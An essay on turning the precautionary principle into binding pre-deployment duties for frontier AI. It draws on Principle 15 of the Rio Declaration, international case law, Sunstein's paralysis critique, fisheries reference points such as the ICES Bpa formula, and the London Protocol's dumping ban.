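# The precautionary principle in binding pre-deployment duties for advanced AI

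## The precautionary principle and what a binding duty has to specify

The precautionary principle holds that when an activity may cause serious harm, a lack of scientific certainty about that harm does not justify postponing measures against it. The principle emerged in environmental law in the 1980s, and governments have since applied it to regulating food, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. More recently, lawyers and legislators have taken it up for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A precautionary rule for such models would usually be a pre-deployment duty, a legal obligation that a developer must meet before releasing a model or putting it to use.

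Turning the precautionary principle into a binding duty takes a good deal of drafting. The principle gives a reason not to delay action, but it does not specify who must do what, on what evidence, or until when.

### The wording of Principle 15

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration* on Environment and Development, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its first sentence, states are to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". The second sentence contains the rule itself, that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

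The first element is the harm, which must be "serious" or "irreversible". Grave damage that nature could repair within a decade therefore qualifies, and so, read literally, does slight damage that lasts forever. The text gives no scale for seriousness or irreversibility. It also covers only environmental damage, so applying it to medicines or AI requires a further argument.

The uncertainty clause in Principle 15 rules out only the argument that a regulator must wait for proof, and sets no minimum level of evidence for acting. Wiener and Rogers (2002) point out in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* that regulators never have full scientific certainty, so the clause leaves open how much evidence is enough. Two declarations by ministers of the North Sea states, reproduced in the annexes to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary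 principle* (2000), differ on this point. In 1987 the ministers accepted that they might have to act before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act even where there was "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". A regulator with strong but incomplete evidence could rely on either declaration, but one with little more than a suspicion would need the later one.

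Principle 15 refers to "cost-effective measures", whereas the Bergen Declaration of 1990 contains almost the same sentence without the word "cost-effective". The addition matters less than critics of precaution sometimes hope, because a cost-effectiveness test identifies the cheapest way of reaching a given goal, while a cost-benefit test assesses whether the goal is worth its price. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden insist on this difference in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article on whether states must regulate AI. If two testing programmes would detect the same hazards in a new model and one costs a tenth as much as the other, Principle 15 favours the cheaper programme but does not address whether either is worth running.

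The first sentence has a further qualifier, "according to their capabilities". The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted these words as allowing richer and poorer states to apply the approach differently in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on mining the seabed beyond national waters. The second sentence leaves another gap because it rules out only one excuse for delay. A government that does nothing because it has no money, or because it prefers the benefits of the activity, does not obviously violate it.

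### Three readings

Writers have drawn very different rules from this material. The philosopher Per Sandin counted nineteen versions of the principle in 1999. Wiener and Rogers cite his count but use three themselves.

On the mildest reading of the precautionary principle, a regulator may not cite incomplete science as a reason for inaction. This is the position of Principle 15. Wiener and Rogers object that it does not answer the real question of what to do, given that some uncertainty always remains.

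A more demanding reading treats uncertainty itself as a reason to restrict an activity. The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. A regulator who follows it may restrict an activity first and study it afterwards. But a regulator who does not know what causes a harm may not know which measure would prevent it.

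On the strictest reading of the precautionary principle, an activity is forbidden until its proponent shows that it poses no risk, or an acceptable one. Defenders of this reading argue that the proponent stands to gain from the activity and is likely to know most about it. Wiener and Rogers grant that shifting the burden of proof can draw information from whoever can supply it most cheaply, but they warn that too demanding a standard of proof amounts to over-regulation. The choice between "no risk" and "acceptable risk" therefore matters a great deal, because no developer could ever prove that there is no risk, but one could show that the risk is acceptable if someone has written down what counts as acceptable and how to show it.

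### Where the principle binds, and whom

The *Rio Declaration* is not itself binding, but states can make its principles binding by writing them into binding rules. For example, the regulations for exploring the deep seabed require states to apply the precautionary approach of Principle 15 when they sponsor a mining contractor. ITLOS held in 2011 that these regulations turn the non-binding statement of that approach into a binding obligation.

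The Chamber also held that precaution is part of the sponsoring state's general obligation of due diligence, even outside the regulations. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so the state must make a proper effort to prevent damage but does not have to guarantee the result. It must make that effort even where evidence about the activity is insufficient, so long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and it breaches the obligation if it disregards them. The Chamber conceded that the content of due diligence is hard to describe precisely, that it changes as knowledge grows, and that riskier activities call for a stricter standard. The opinion therefore requires a state to take plausible risks seriously but does not specify which tests it should demand.

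Whether the principle binds states that have signed nothing is a separate matter. It would do so if it were customary international law, the body of rules that arises from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. The European Commission asserted in 2000 that precaution had become a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". The Commission was hardly a neutral observer, because the European Union was then in dispute with the United States over hormones in beef. International courts and panels have been more reserved:

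- In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), ruling on those hormones, found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".
- In 2006 a WTO panel on biotech products noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as customary law.
- In 2010 the International Court of Justice, in a case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, accepted that a precautionary approach may help to interpret a treaty, and denied that it reverses the burden of proof.
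- In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber spoke of "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law".

A trend does not amount to a rule, but ITLOS used firmer language in May 2024. In an advisory opinion on climate change that Druzin and colleagues quote, it said that where certainty is lacking, states "must apply the precautionary approach". That opinion also concerned a duty that a treaty already imposed, to protect the sea from pollution.

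The principle has a firmer legal position inside the European Union, where the treaties state that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" and the General Court has extended the principle to health and consumer safety. The Commission wrote its Communication to explain how it meant to use the principle. The document is guidance and does not change the law, but it remains one of the more careful attempts to make precaution workable. Wiener and Rogers, who are sceptical of grand principles, call it one of the most nuanced versions and note how close it comes to the American executive order on regulation then in force.

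The European Commission allows authorities to invoke the precautionary principle only when someone has identified a potentially harmful effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision about what risk a society will accept, and doing nothing can be legitimate. If authorities do act, the Commission holds them to the same tests as any other risk regulation. Measures must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. Authorities should look for less restrictive alternatives, though a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. They should treat comparable situations alike. For consistency, they should also keep measures similar in scope and nature to those in equivalent fields where the data are complete, which prevents them from treating a risk more severely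 just because it is uncertain.

The Commission asks for a comparison of the costs and benefits of action and inaction, over the short and long term. It wants an economic analysis where feasible, but gives the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. Finally, it asks for review of precautionary measures, which are provisional and last as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high to impose on society. The Commission ties their duration to the progress of knowledge rather than a fixed date, and expects research to continue in the meantime.

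### Whether the principle obliges states to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already requires states to act against the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Some stages of their argument are stronger than others.

In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, more than a third of respondents thought AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This shows that many specialists consider catastrophe possible, but not how probable they think it is, and Druzin and colleagues don't claim that the probability is high. They place AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, rather than those scientists accept but whose likelihood they debate. That may well be enough for the "plausible indications" test of 2011.

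Next they have to extend the principle beyond environmental law. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, and the opening of the *Rio Declaration*, which puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. They also report the contrary view of the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. The WTO's 1998 remark suggests the same.

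The last stage turns permission to act into an obligation. Druzin and colleagues rely on the word "shall" in Principle 15 and on Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade of the International Court of Justice, who wrote that the principle could be read as an obligation to act. They also cite the due diligence reasoning of the seabed opinion and a 2009 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which found against Romania for failing to assess industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. They would base the obligation on the right to life, because human rights courts already have jurisdiction to hear complaints and it might be hard to find any other tribunal that could hear a case about AI.

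The weaker view is that the principle merely justifies regulation. James Crawford wrote in a standard textbook on international law that precautionary regulation "is justified when there is no clear evidence about a particular risk ...". A good deal of case law supports at least this view. WTO judges have allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, and the European Court of Justice has upheld restrictions where studies were inconclusive. In such cases, governments were defending measures they had already taken.

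There is less authority for a duty to act, and the strongest comes from settings where a treaty had already placed a duty on the state. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the law of the sea. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is binding, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not specifically address existential risk. Their extension of the principle is arguable, and no court has adopted it.

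This dispute matters less than one might expect to anyone drafting a pre-deployment duty, because a statute has to supply the duty's content either way. A legislature may regulate even if the principle only justifies regulation, and if the principle obliges a government to act, due diligence still leaves it wide discretion over what to do. Druzin and colleagues suggest the strictest content available, which is that states should not authorise AI products for the market until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They admit that a reversed burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The same phrase appears in the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982. It states that where potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed", a sentence that critics of precaution have long quoted.

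### The charge of paralysis

The best-known of those critics is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who does not object to the weak version, under which a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) criticizes a strong version that demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that this rule gives no guidance, whereas the usual complaint is that it is too strict. Every available course, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk, so on his account the rule forbids them all.

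He identifies several ways a precaution can do harm. It may deprive people of benefits, as when lengthy testing keeps a useful drug from patients. It may push them towards a substitute with its own risks, such as coal in a country that gives up nuclear power. It may also cost enough to make people poorer and so damage their health.

In Sunstein's arsenic example, the United States was considering lowering the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, although the stricter limit might prevent as few as six. The change would cost over $200 million a year, and regulatory spending may itself lead to deaths by lowering incomes. Estimates of the spending that leads to one additional death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, with one careful study at $15 million. Spending $200 million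 would therefore lead to about 29 deaths at the lowest estimate, 4 at the highest and 13 at the study's figure. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, and he acknowledges that researchers dispute the link between regulatory cost and mortality. But under the strong version of the principle, a possible loss of life is enough to trigger precaution, so both the old limit and the new one trigger it.

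Wiener and Rogers reach the same result with a shorter argument. A precautionary regulation is itself a human activity, so if every activity must be proved safe before it goes ahead, the regulation must be too. The strictest reading of the principle therefore "could swallow itself".

Sunstein also explains why people fail to notice this. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, fear risks that come easily to mind, and look at one hazard at a time. The principle seems to give clear advice only because they overlook some of the consequences. This is a fair account of many public scares, but it applies less where specialists have compared a particular hazard with the alternatives.

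Critics of AI regulation have built on this work. John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while there is no consensus on its existential risk, so governments should postpone regulation until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warned in 2019 that precaution would limit innovation and discourage adoption, which would hold back growth and social progress. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that regulators designed their precautionary frameworks for an earlier kind of AI, which made predictions from large data sets, and that those frameworks fit generative models badly. It would prefer rules for specific applications.

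The point about benefits is valid, since a duty that delays a useful model also delays its benefits, and some people's health may suffer as a result. The case for postponement is weaker. It treats the absence of consensus as a reason to wait, which even the mild reading rules out, and it assumes that the knowledge will arrive before the damage. Small island states met the same argument in the climate negotiations of 1991, and the ambassador of Vanuatu replied, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The two sides disagree about whether AI resembles climate change in this respect, and the principle cannot settle that question. The rules by application that AEI prefers suit harms that depend on how someone uses a model, but they give regulators little control over a capability that is already present when the developer releases the model.

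Sunstein leaves more room for precaution than some of his followers do. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he accepted that when no probability can be assigned to a potential catastrophe, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense", and he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for such cases. Druzin and colleagues emphasize this concession, with some justification. Two philosophers have tried to state more exactly when precaution avoids the objection that it leads to paralysis.

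Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is absurd because it would forbid even crossing a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and the options they reject have outcomes they could not accept. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

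Arsenic in water fails these conditions because regulators had at least rough estimates of the likely deaths. Frontier AI arguably meets the condition on probabilities, since experts offer estimates but have no record of past cases to base them on. It meets the condition on unacceptable outcomes if the catastrophic scenarios are realistic. The condition on gains is the hardest to meet. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, so Gardiner's rule gives that person no reason to support a ban. But if a duty delays a release by some weeks for testing, the gain forgone is small, and many people could agree that they care little about it compared with the catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a narrow duty much better than a broad prohibition. They would not satisfy a critic who thinks that even a short delay could be disastrous, for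 instance because a less careful rival would pull ahead.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers that critic more directly. He requires that a version of the principle not recommend a precaution if the same version would also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass this consistency test, he prefers the less costly. In the arsenic case, if the rule is "act against any possible loss of life", both the old limit and the $200 million bill trigger it, so the rule cannot consistently recommend the stricter limit. If the rule is "act against a possible loss of 50 or more lives a year", the old limit triggers it, with a worst case above 100, but the bill does not, because even the highest estimate is about 29. This version can therefore consistently recommend the stricter limit.

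Steel's requirement therefore dissolves the paradox, but only by using the number 50, which the principle does not supply. A different number would have given a different answer. The same problem arises with AI. If a bare possibility of harm is enough to justify a testing duty, then the bare possibility that the duty lets a careless rival take the lead is enough to reject it. A drafter who requires stronger evidence of harm from AI must also require it for harm from the duty, and the evidence will determine which possibilities count. Both philosophers rescue the principle by adding a threshold of harm, a standard of evidence and a limit on the precautionary measure, all of which Principle 15 lacks.

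### Seven points that a duty must settle

A statute has to add the same things and several others that matter more in law than in philosophy. Seven points recur wherever legislators have made precaution a legal duty.

The *trigger* is the fact or finding that brings the duty into force. For AI there are three main candidates. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability threshold is based on what tests show a model can do, or fail to rule out. A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and size of harm. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, but it is only a rough sign of danger. Risk is the hardest of the three to estimate, though it is what the law is ultimately meant to limit.

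The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce the evidence, and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The European Commission notes that European law already places this burden on producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, which are treated as hazardous until their makers show otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to shift the burden to producers case by case, but declined to make that a general rule.

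The *standard of evidence*, meaning how strong the evidence must be, is a separate choice. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before it could regulate benzene. The European Commission would let authorities act on the view of a minority of scientists, provided that minority is credible and reputable. Evidence about frontier models comes largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Specialists disagree about how much weight to give these tests.

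Measurements can be wrong, so a careful rule starts to apply before the danger point. The gap between the level that triggers action and the level held to be dangerous is the *safety margin*. Toxicologists have long applied a safety factor when setting a substance's acceptable daily intake, and they use a larger factor when the data are poorer. For substances known to cause cancer or damage genes, they set no acceptable intake. Fisheries treaties create a similar margin with numerical reference points for fish stocks.

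The *default on silence* is what the law lets happen if the authority does not decide in time. Principle 15 does not address this default, and drafters easily overlook it. Silence normally keeps a product off the market under prior approval but lets it go ahead under notification, so an understaffed office can block everything in the first case and blocks nothing in the second.

*Review* determines how long the duty stays in its original form. The WTO's unusually exact rule on provisional food-safety measures sets four conditions, all of which must be met. A government may adopt such a measure only where scientific evidence is insufficient, and must base it on the pertinent information available. It may keep the measure only if it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable period. If nobody had to seek that information, a measure that lasts until the science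 is clear could last indefinitely.

Finally, the duty has to specify the *sanction*, meaning what follows from a breach and who bears it. Precaution in international law mostly binds states, and a developer can ignore an obligation that binds only its government. The seabed mining regime partly solves this problem. For some minerals, its standard exploration contract requires the mining company itself to take a precautionary approach, and the sponsoring state has to see that it does. A pre-deployment duty for AI needs to bind the developer in some comparable way. If the penalty is small compared with the value of an early release, it is cheaper for the developer to file the required documents and leave the risk as it was.

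## Fishing and dumping at sea: treaty clauses turned into numerical levels

Two treaties from the mid-1990s, one on fishing and one on dumping waste at sea, attached measurable levels to the precautionary approach. Each has a general clause close to Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration* and also settles several points that Principle 15 leaves open, including the trigger, the safety margin and the burden of proof.

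The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) covers fish that move between national waters and the high seas. It entered into force on 11 December 2001, according to i-law's legal reference service *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Most of its provisions concern the high seas, but its article on precaution also binds coastal states in their own waters.

### Limits, targets and actions agreed in advance

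Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement goes further than Principle 15 by requiring states to be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". A state that applied the same quota rule to a well-surveyed stock and an unsurveyed one would find it hard to claim that it had complied.

States must also determine reference points for each stock and decide what they will do if the stock passes them. Annex II to the Agreement describes a reference point as an estimated value derived through an agreed scientific procedure. A limit reference point marks the edge of safe biological limits, within which a stock can produce its maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch it can support over the long term. A target reference point is the level managers aim for. Management strategies must ensure that "the risk of exceeding limit reference points is very low", but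 they may exceed a target in some years if they do not do so "on average". When the limit is a stock size, "exceeding" it means falling below it.

When a stock approaches a reference point, states must take measures to keep it from passing that point, and if it passes anyway, they must take the agreed action "without delay". Agreeing on the action some years in advance has a political advantage, because ministers mostly do not yet know which ports will lose from a cut, as they would if they negotiated it in a bad year. They can still abandon the rule when a bad year comes, but everyone will be able to see that they have done so.

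A new fishery has no history from which to estimate a limit. The Agreement allows such fisheries but requires states to adopt cautious measures "as soon as possible", including limits on catch and fishing effort, and to keep them until there are enough data to assess whether the fishery is sustainable. States then replace them with measures based on that assessment, which should allow the fishery to develop gradually where appropriate. The first restrictions have no fixed end date, so a fleet that wants to expand has a reason to help collect the data. However, because the Agreement requires these restrictions only "as soon as possible", boats may start fishing before any limit exists.

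### Putting a number on "very low"

Annex II gives no figure for a "very low" risk. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body that advises governments on catches in the north-east Atlantic, uses 5%. For long-lived stocks with a full assessment, ICES aims for the highest long-term yield that keeps the spawning stock above its limit with at least 95% probability (*Advice on fishing opportunities*, 2022). European Union law contains the same figure in a multiannual plan for the Baltic Sea. The environmental group FishSec (2025) describes the plan's safeguard as keeping the risk of falling below the limit under 5%.

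ICES calls the limit Blim. It is the weight of spawning fish below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join the stock. Scientists cannot weigh a stock directly, so they estimate it from catches and surveys. If their estimate is exactly at the limit, there is roughly an even chance that the true stock is already below it. ICES therefore sets a higher, precautionary level, Bpa:

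Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 × σ)

Here σ is the uncertainty of the stock estimate. In *Bpa from Blim*, part of the documentation for a piece of ICES software, Magnusson defines it as the standard error of the logarithm of spawning biomass in the latest year of the assessment. A σ of 0.2 means, loosely, that the estimate is typically wrong by about 20%.

The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean. If the errors in the logarithm of the estimate follow that distribution, an estimate 1.645σ above the limit on the logarithmic scale leaves a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit. The exponential converts this distance back into tonnes, which makes the margin a percentage of the limit.

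For a stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes, a σ of 0.2 gives an exponent of 0.329 and a multiplier of 1.39, so the precautionary level is about 139,000 tonnes. A σ of 0.4 gives an exponent of 0.658 and a multiplier of 1.93, so the level is about 193,000 tonnes. Doubling the uncertainty more than doubles the margin above the limit, from 39,000 to 93,000 tonnes.

Real stocks show a similar spread. ICES (2024) applied the formula to blue whiting, a small relative of cod that many countries fish in the north-east Atlantic, and ICES (2025) applied it to hake, counting females only. For cod in the western English Channel and the southern Celtic Seas, ICES (2025) simply multiplied the limit by 1.4, which is close to the formula's result for a σ of 0.2.

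| Stock | Limit (tonnes) | σ | Precautionary level (tonnes) | Margin above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, good data | 100,000 | 0.2 | 139,000 | 39% |
| Worked example, poor data | 100,000 | 0.4 | 193,000 | 93% |
| Hake (females) | 61,563 | 0.147 | 78,405 | 27% |
| Blue whiting | 1,500,000 | 0.246 | 2,250,000 | 50% |
| Celtic and Channel cod | 4,200 | standard multiplier | 5,800 | 38% |

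### What poor data costs the fleet

The margin affects catches through the rule ICES uses to turn a stock estimate into advice. FMSY is the fishing pressure that gives the largest long-term yield, and ICES advises fishing at that rate when the stock is at or above a trigger level. Below the trigger, it reduces the rate in proportion, so for a stock at 80% of the trigger it advises 80% of FMSY. In principle, the trigger is the lower end of the range within which a stock would fluctuate if it were fished at FMSY. Scientists seldom have enough observations to estimate that range, and an ICES workshop in 2022 noted that for a large majority of stocks the trigger is the precautionary level.

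If scientists estimate the stock in the worked example at 150,000 tonnes with a σ of 0.2, the estimate is above the trigger of 139,000 tonnes and the fleet may fish at the full rate. With a σ of 0.4, the same estimate is well below the trigger of 193,000 tonnes, and ICES would advise only 78% of that rate. With the same number of fish in the sea, the fleet loses more than a fifth of its permitted fishing pressure because the measurement is worse. It could regain some of it by carrying observers, keeping accurate logbooks and supporting better surveys.

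This incentive disappears if the stock is large enough to exceed both triggers. It is also weak for individual skippers because the whole fleet shares it, so a skipper who misreports a catch bears only a small part of the resulting uncertainty. The incentive also fails where ICES uses a standard multiplier, as for Celtic cod, because a better survey doesn't change the margin until scientists estimate a σ for that stock.

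A more basic difficulty is that σ measures the error of an estimate assuming the underlying model is right. The *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring* raised the estimate of the mackerel spawning stock by 60%, largely because it changed its assumptions about how many fish die of natural causes. That revision favoured the fleet. Suppose a revision in the other direction divided the estimate by 1.6 and left the limit unchanged. A stock that had seemed to be exactly at its precautionary level would then be below its limit in every row of the table except the hypothetical one with poor data, where more than three-quarters of the margin would be gone.

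If a stock falls below its limit, ICES looks for a fishing rate that would bring it back above the limit in the short term, and advises zero catch if no such rate exists. Under its technical guidelines (ICES, 2024), a rate qualifies if it gives the stock a better than 50% chance of being above the limit in the year after the advice applies. So ICES wants 95% confidence that a stock is above the limit, but will advise some fishing on a depleted stock if recovery is more likely than not. This spares fishing communities some closures but makes recovery slower or less certain.

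The advice is arguably less cautious than the treaty in another respect. Annex II treats the fishing rate that produces MSY as a minimum standard for *limit* reference points, and the risk of exceeding a limit should be very low. ICES advises fishing at that rate when a stock is healthy, so ordinary errors will push actual fishing above it fairly often. However, ICES caps the rate to keep the long-term risk to the spawning stock within 5%. Whether that satisfies Annex II depends on whether one interprets the relevant limit as the rate of fishing or the size of the stock.

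### Stocks that nobody has measured well

For many stocks, scientists have neither the limit nor the σ that the formula requires. The 2022 workshop counted 138 of 258 stocks on which ICES was giving the precautionary advice it reserves for data-limited stocks. Under Annex II, when information is poor or absent, states must set provisional reference points, which they may base on similar, better-known stocks, and monitor the fishery more closely so that they can revise those points later.

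ICES has several methods for such stocks. The crudest takes recent catches and subtracts 20% as a precautionary buffer, unless other evidence suggests that the stock is in good condition. Another uses catch figures from an area with similar environmental conditions where scientists have worked out reference points, and subtracts the same 20%. A third adjusts the advice according to the trend in a survey index, by at most 20% in either direction. If the buffer applies as well, the largest possible cut is 36%, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

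Newer methods use more of the available evidence. In 2025, ICES (2025) calculated its advice for one data-poor stock by multiplying the previous advice by four factors:

- 0.94, because the average catch per trip had fallen by 6% between two periods;
- 0.98, because the fish in the catch were slightly shorter than expected under sustainable fishing;
- 0.93, because the latest index, 927 kilograms per trip, was below a trigger of 1,000;
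- 0.95, a general precautionary multiplier based on the life history of the species, meant to keep the stock above its limit with 95% probability.

Together these factors reduce the advised catch by about 19%, to 1,889 tonnes. The trigger of 1,000 kilograms is provisional, set by ICES at 1.4 times the lowest index ever observed, the same multiplier it used for Celtic cod. Nobody knows the true limit for this stock, but the advice still includes a catch figure and a margin, and it has a date for revision because it covers only 2026 and 2027. The fishery remains open and regulated, with a smaller catch because the data are poor.

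### How the stocks have fared

The results are mixed, and they are limited evidence about the rules themselves because ICES only advises and governments set the quotas. Norway, the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and the United Kingdom have agreed on a long-term strategy for blue whiting, yet according to ICES (2025), fishing pressure on the stock has been above the recommended rate, FMSY, since 2014. The fleets caught 1,797,260 tonnes in 2024. For 2025, ICES advised no more than 1,447,054 tonnes, about a fifth less.

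Even so, the spawning stock has been above its trigger since 1997. A decade of fishing too hard has not yet pushed the stock down to a dangerous level, though that may be due as much to good numbers of young fish as to the margin. ICES warned in 2024 that surveys showed few fish born in 2022 and 2023.

In the Celtic Seas, by contrast, ICES (2025) reports that fishing pressure has fallen over the past decade while the number of stocks below their limit has risen, with many stocks producing few young fish in recent years. ICES advised zero catch in 2026 for haddock, cod, whiting and herring in the Celtic Sea, according to WeAreAquaculture's *ICES issues 2026 fishing advice for key European regions*. Fishing pressure is the only variable that managers control directly, so a rule that acts on it cannot restore a stock that is failing to breed for other reasons. The Celtic Sea advice also shows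 that the zero-catch step is used in practice, at least in scientific advice.

Herring in the Baltic's Gulf of Riga is above all its reference points. FishSec's *Overview ICES advice on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities* (2025) reports that ICES still lowered its recommended maximum catch for the stock from 45,235 to 34,367 tonnes, after spawning biomass declined somewhat. Another Baltic herring stock was growing because an unusually large number of fish were born in 2022, but it remained below its precautionary level.

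*Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice*, a briefing by the environmental group ClientEarth, accuses managers of "routinely" setting quotas higher than scientists recommend. ClientEarth campaigns for stricter quotas, so it is not a neutral source, but the blue whiting record is consistent with its claim. The briefing also criticises the advice itself, because ICES answers requests from the managers whose decisions it is supposed to inform. An agency that let AI developers frame the questions for their own evaluators would face much the same criticism.

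The reference points are not firmly settled. ICES regards its MSY reference points as valid for only five to ten years, because ecosystems change. Silvar-Viladomiu (2021) found that reference points had changed mainly because of changes in their definition and in the technical basis for estimating them. The 2022 workshop called the ICES guidelines "complex, convoluted" and said that the scientists who use them do not always understand them well or follow them. Participants at a follow-up meeting could not reach a consensus on simpler rules for defining the limit (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022, *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)*). One proposal was to set many limits as a fraction of the unfished stock, but people have fished North Sea cod for so long that its unfished stock is difficult to estimate. The participants also discussed stocks for which no quota could meet the standard,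 because they have more than a 5% risk of falling below the limit even if nobody fishes them.

### Dumping at sea: a ban with a list of exceptions

The London Protocol (1996) replaces the usual approach to pollution, in which governments list what is forbidden, with a list of what they may allow. It entered into force on 24 March 2006, according to i-law. Article 4 requires states to prohibit the dumping of any waste except the kinds in Annex 1. As adopted, that annex had seven entries:

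- dredged material
- sewage sludge
- fish waste
- vessels, platforms and other man-made structures
- inert, inorganic geological material
- organic material of natural origin
- bulky items mainly of iron, steel, concrete and similarly harmless materials, from places such as small islands with no practicable alternative

A listed waste still needs a permit, which the Protocol defines as permission granted in advance, so the waste may not be dumped if the authority never answers. The applicant must show that they have considered re-use, recycling and treatment, and the authority must refuse the permit if appropriate opportunities for these exist "without undue risks to human health or the environment or disproportionate costs". Annex 2 also prohibits dumping a waste whose make-up is so poorly known that the authority cannot judge its possible effects on people or the environment.

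The general precautionary clause in Article 3 matters much less than the ban in Article 4. It calls for preventative measures when there is "reason to believe" that waste is "likely to cause harm", even without conclusive evidence of a causal link. It covers less serious harm than Principle 15 does, but seems to require a higher probability of harm. This difference hardly matters for unlisted waste, because Article 4 bans dumping it whether or not anyone has reason to expect harm.

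The Protocol also treats the two articles differently in disputes. It provides for compulsory arbitration, but a state may declare when joining that disputes about the precautionary clause, or about the paragraph on making polluters pay, can go to arbitration only with its consent. Estonia made such a declaration in 2013, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (1996). The Protocol offers no such opt-out for the ban and its list. Apparently the negotiators were more willing to let arbitrators apply a list than decide what precaution requires.

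Several clauses address Sunstein's objection that a precaution may create new risks. States must not transfer damage from one part of the environment to another, and the authority must compare dumping with the alternatives, including their hazards and costs. Ships may dump anything if that appears to be the only way to avert a threat to life and will very probably do less damage than would otherwise occur. A state may also issue an emergency permit for an unlisted waste if there is an unacceptable threat and no other feasible solution, but it must first consult the countries likely to be affected and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which administers the treaty. To prevent evasion, the Protocol also forbids states to export waste to other countries for dumping.

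The list can change, though not quickly. In October 2022 the parties voted to remove sewage sludge from it, and states may issue no new permits for dumping sludge once the amendment is in force (IMO, 2022). By then the practice had already declined considerably, and many regional treaties and national laws prohibited it, according to an IMO statement quoted in the shipping newspaper DCN. The parties thus tightened the rule when doing so required little change from them. States that want to move faster may do so alone. Finland, for instance, has prohibited dumping everything on the list except dredged material.

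Enforcement is the weak part of the Protocol. Each state must prevent and, if necessary, punish violations by ships that fly its flag or load in its territory, but the Protocol sets no penalties. Under its compliance procedure, the parties' meeting can offer a state "advice, assistance or co-operation". Warships and other vessels with sovereign immunity are exempt, though their governments are supposed to make them act consistently with the Protocol.

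### The Action List

Wastes of the same listed kind can differ in how harmful they are. Mud dredged from a harbour, for example, may be clean or full of heavy metals. Annex 2 therefore requires every state to draw up an Action List for screening candidate wastes by the harmful substances they contain or the biological responses they cause. States must give priority to toxic, persistent substances that accumulate in living things, such as mercury, cadmium and petroleum hydrocarbons.

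The list must specify an upper level for each substance and may specify a lower one. States should set the upper level to avoid acute and chronic effects on human health or on sensitive marine organisms. An applicant may not dump waste that exceeds the upper level unless treatment or other management makes it acceptable. Waste below the lower level should be considered of little environmental concern. Waste between the two levels needs a more detailed assessment before the authority can decide.

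Having two levels reserves the expensive work for cases where it is most likely to change the decision. A single low level would require a full study of nearly clean mud, while a single high level would let moderately contaminated mud through without one. However, the lower level is optional, and the text is unclear about how to classify waste below the upper level in a country that has not set a lower one. The more cautious reading is that all of it needs detailed assessment.

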